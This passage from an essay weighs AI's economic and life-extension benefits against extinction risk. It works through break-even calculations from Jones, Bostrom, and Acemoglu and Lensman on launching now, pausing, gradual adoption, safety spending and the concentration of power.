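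Nobody can observe which gamma is right for a choice like this. With a gamma of exactly 1, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited income. Jones finds that unappealing, and most people would probably agree with him. If gamma is 2 or more, economic growth alone can't justify a risk close to the 10 to 20 percent that Hinton guesses.

### Why longer life counts for so much

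The last column of the table is very different because a longer life does not lose value in the way that extra money does. A person who already has three televisions gets little from a fourth, but an extra year at today's income is worth the full 6 units. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80 and left incomes unchanged, the break-even risk would be:

1 − (40 × 6) ÷ (80 × 6) = 50 percent

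Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people can expect to live. A person might reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI to avoid dying of cancer. This makes medical benefits a much stronger argument for AI than greater wealth.

But the 50 percent figure assumes that the second 40 years are worth as much as the first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. If later years count for less, the break-even risk is lower.

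Jones's assumption about medicine is also very generous. In his model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the benefits researchers have measured so far, such as better breast screening, are far smaller. Under a limit on AI, people would lose only the extra years that the permitted AI could not provide.

### AI now or AI later

The calculations so far mostly compare AI now with never having it, but many proposals would only delay it. Suppose people have 40 years left to live, AI would multiply incomes by ten, and launching it today carries a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. Using the second formula, and counting every year equally whenever it comes, the expected values are:

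- Launch now: 0.95 × 40 × 6.9 = 262.2
- Wait five years: (5 × 6) + (1 − p) × 35 × 6.9 = 30 + 241.5 × (1 − p)

Here p is the risk after the delay. The two values are equal when 1 − p = (262.2 − 30) ÷ 241.5, or about 0.9615, so p is about 3.85 percent. Waiting therefore has the higher value if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.15 percentage points, a little under a quarter of the original 5 percent.

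The delay only has to cut the risk slightly because people live fairly well while they wait, with each year worth 6 units instead of 6.9. Under the logarithmic formula they give up more, and the delay has to cut the risk by about 3.2 percentage points. Under the second formula, a five-year delay is not worthwhile if the initial risk is below about 1.6 percent, even if the delay makes AI perfectly safe.

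A shorter delay needs a much smaller reduction in risk to justify it. A one-month safety review would be worth it if it cut the 5 percent risk by about 0.017 percentage points, or one chance in 6,000. Someone could reject a five-year pause because of AI's benefits and still have no good reason to oppose the 30-day government review that American companies can now volunteer for, since it would barely delay those benefits.

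In *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* (2024), Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses. An error in the original code affected the calculated best length of a pause. After correcting it in August 2025, he reported that pausing was the best choice for some inputs. Such calculations are easy to get wrong, and a reader should check whether a conclusion holds for different inputs before relying on it.

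### People who die waiting

The five-year example leaves out the people who would die during the delay, who are central to Bostrom's paper. About 170,000 people already die every day, so he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He argues that because superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, refusing to build it is dangerous too.

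In his simplest calculation, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

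He then assumes that the danger falls as safety research progresses. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but more people die before they can benefit. The table shows the optimal waiting times in his model when every year of life counts equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
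| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall turns a risk of 20 percent into 18 percent. A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly. If research hardly helps, waiting achieves little, and if research works very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit.

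These results depend heavily on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom gives each year 3 percent less weight than the one before, the recommended wait goes from nothing to 29 years for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. The discount greatly reduces the value of the centuries of extra life but barely changes how much dying soon counts.

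His model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so almost 12 percent of people would die in five years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, or less than 4 percent in five years. If the risk is 5 percent, a five-year delay could not be worthwhile under his figures even if it removed the danger completely, but at the real death rate it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to below about 1.7 percent. The deaths are still a serious reason against waiting, but they do not rule out a delay of a few years.

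Bostrom's practical advice is less hasty than his 97 percent figure suggests. He expects safety research to be most productive once people have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it directly. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause before using the system widely, for a few months or years in many of his scenarios. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for racing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His advice to move quickly at first is sensible only if somebody can make the companies pause once they have such a system.

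### Adopting slowly while learning

Companies could also release AI for some purposes and hold it back for others. Economists more often worry that companies adopt new technology too slowly (Gans 2024), but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show how adoption could be too fast. In their model, a new technology makes every part of the economy grow faster but may have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some industries cannot go back to the old technology. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that chatbots harm learning.

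The longer people wait without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. Acemoglu and Lensman begin with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least harm, and to spread it faster as confidence grows. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth by 0.6 percentage points.

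If AI raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but this estimate assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes a disaster worse too. The loss from waiting is small compared with the gains from a long future of rapid growth. The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

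This counts against the idea that greater benefits always justify looser limits. Companies will also tend to move too quickly, because they receive the profits but bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses or barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts for AI. The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early adoption is valuable if using AI in a few places reveals problems that nobody would find otherwise. But years of using chatbots without serious problems would still reveal little about superintelligence.

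### Paying to reduce the risk

People may not have to choose between AI's benefits and safety if they can spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output to deal with Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

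The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

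Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about two thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was very small or the spending did little to reduce it.

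These sums count only people alive today and assume a risk well below the 5 to 10 percent that the typical AI researcher gave in a survey Jones cites. But Jones is guessing how much the money would reduce the risk. He does not identify safety projects that could use hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and researchers might run out of useful ideas long before spending reached that level. His calculation supports spending much more as long as new projects still reduce the risk, and it does not require anyone to give up AI's benefits beyond what the spending costs. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

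### Future generations

All the break-even figures above count mainly the interests of people alive now, but extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later from existing. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10,000 years of human history on average, while a five-year delay would postpone AI's benefits by only five years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, and he deliberately leaves future generations out of his 2026 calculations.

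Defenders of a quick launch can reply that people have no duty to create future generations, and that few voters or governments act as if such a duty exists. Bostrom makes the second point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong. A critic there answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much further for nuclear waste, and that earlier generations, if they had considered only themselves, would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

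Another reply, from Jones, is that future generations also benefit if AI lengthens life, so giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk instead of lowering it. In one version of his model, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent. But that result assumes the choice is between having AI now and never having it. If people can have AI a few years later at a lower risk, future generations can have longer lives and a better chance of existing.

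Someone who doubts that future people count equally can still give them some weight. When Jones includes only as many future people as are alive today, the best amount to spend on safety in his main example rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output.

### Risk without consent

Nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. In another comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objects that the comparison with surgery leaves out what the patient wants. People may care about their children or about living in a world they understand, not just about how many good years they can expect.

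The break-even risk also differs from person to person. Under the second formula, someone with half the average income would accept a risk of about 26 percent in exchange for ten times as much income, while someone with twice the average would accept only about 6 percent. Old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy ones. Anyone who would get none of the gains should not accept any risk for them, so the gamble can be bad for millions of people even when a calculation based on average income favors it.

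Bostrom's best answer is that waiting also causes deaths among people who did not agree to wait. A woman with incurable cancer, for example, did not consent to a five-year pause. Governments also routinely expose people to small risks without asking each of them, as when they set speed limits or allow coal power stations. They could hardly decide anything if every person had a veto.

But this is an argument for letting the public decide through a fair political process, not for letting a company decide. Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival have reason to accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. Most Americans say that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it. The public may be wrong about the danger, but a company that claims to act for everyone's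 benefit should at least have to persuade it first.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Another objection is that these calculations give precise answers even though nobody has precise inputs for them. A 5 percent risk is below both break-even figures in the first illustration, while a 20 percent risk is below one and above the other. Informed people give estimates throughout that range. Experts can also be badly wrong about technologies they understand much better than AI. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of the Castle Bravo bomb's designers, who badly underestimated its force.

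The calculations are still useful because they show what someone must believe to support a policy. A person who values income by the second formula and expects AI to bring wealth but not longer life can favour launching it now over never having it only if they believe the risk is below about 13 percent. If they refuse to give any probability, they cannot claim that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

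Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 25 percent, which averages 13 percent. Under the second formula, launching at once is then worth about 240 units, the same as never having AI. But if five years of testing would reveal which risk was the true one, people could launch in the safe case and refuse in the dangerous one:

30 + (0.5 × 0.99 × 35 × 6.9) + (0.5 × 35 × 6) ≈ 254.5

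Waiting is better by about 14 units, although it has not made AI itself safer. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model with imperfect safety tests, where the best policy is to launch sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly. That policy works only if the tests are informative and the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Whether waiting lowers the risk

A delay might also achieve nothing. Safety researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them. If companies keep collecting chips and improving algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom adds that work might move to secret projects, less careful companies, or countries that never agreed to stop. People would also remain exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might have helped prevent.

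In the five-year example, a delay would reduce the expected value by about 1 percent compared with launching now if it left the risk at 5 percent, and by about 2 percent if it raised the risk to 6 percent. These modest losses would be larger if AI could greatly lengthen life, because some people would die before benefiting from it.

The best reply is to make a pause depend on progress instead of fixed dates. Researchers could say in advance which tests a system must pass, and governments could fund the work while companies wait. A pause late in development would let researchers study the system they are worried about. Bostrom also likes the idea of a leading company using some of its head start for extra safety work, though he notes that current leads are only a few months. Supporters of an earlier or longer pause should explain what people would learn during it that they could not learn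 while development continued.

### Limits and the concentration of power

Enforcing a strict limit may require an authority powerful enough to monitor data centres, track chips and punish secret research. Bostrom fears that a national pause with an exception for the military could make a coup easier, and that a worldwide ban could lead towards global totalitarianism. A temporary ban might also become permanent if officials keep finding reasons to extend it.

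These dangers belong in the calculation. Suppose a five-year delay cuts the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 3 percent, which is 0.85 percentage points more than the cut needed to justify the delay. If the delay also created a 1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction, that added risk would exceed the 0.85-point margin, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

But unlimited development can also concentrate power. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with the Oxford philosopher, describes how this could happen if AI began to improve itself. A company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady, but if progress suddenly speeds up, the first company to reach that point could gain the equivalent of many years' lead. A limit that prevented such a jump could leave power more evenly spread.

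A very dangerous ability can also be safer when only a few people have it. Jones remarks in his slides on safety spending that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare. That is little comfort to countries without them, and an AI monopoly could be worse, since its owner could use it for far more than threats. The risk of tyranny is a good reason to prefer limits that need little secrecy or force, such as public safety tests, and to give stricter limits an end date that only an elected legislature can extend.
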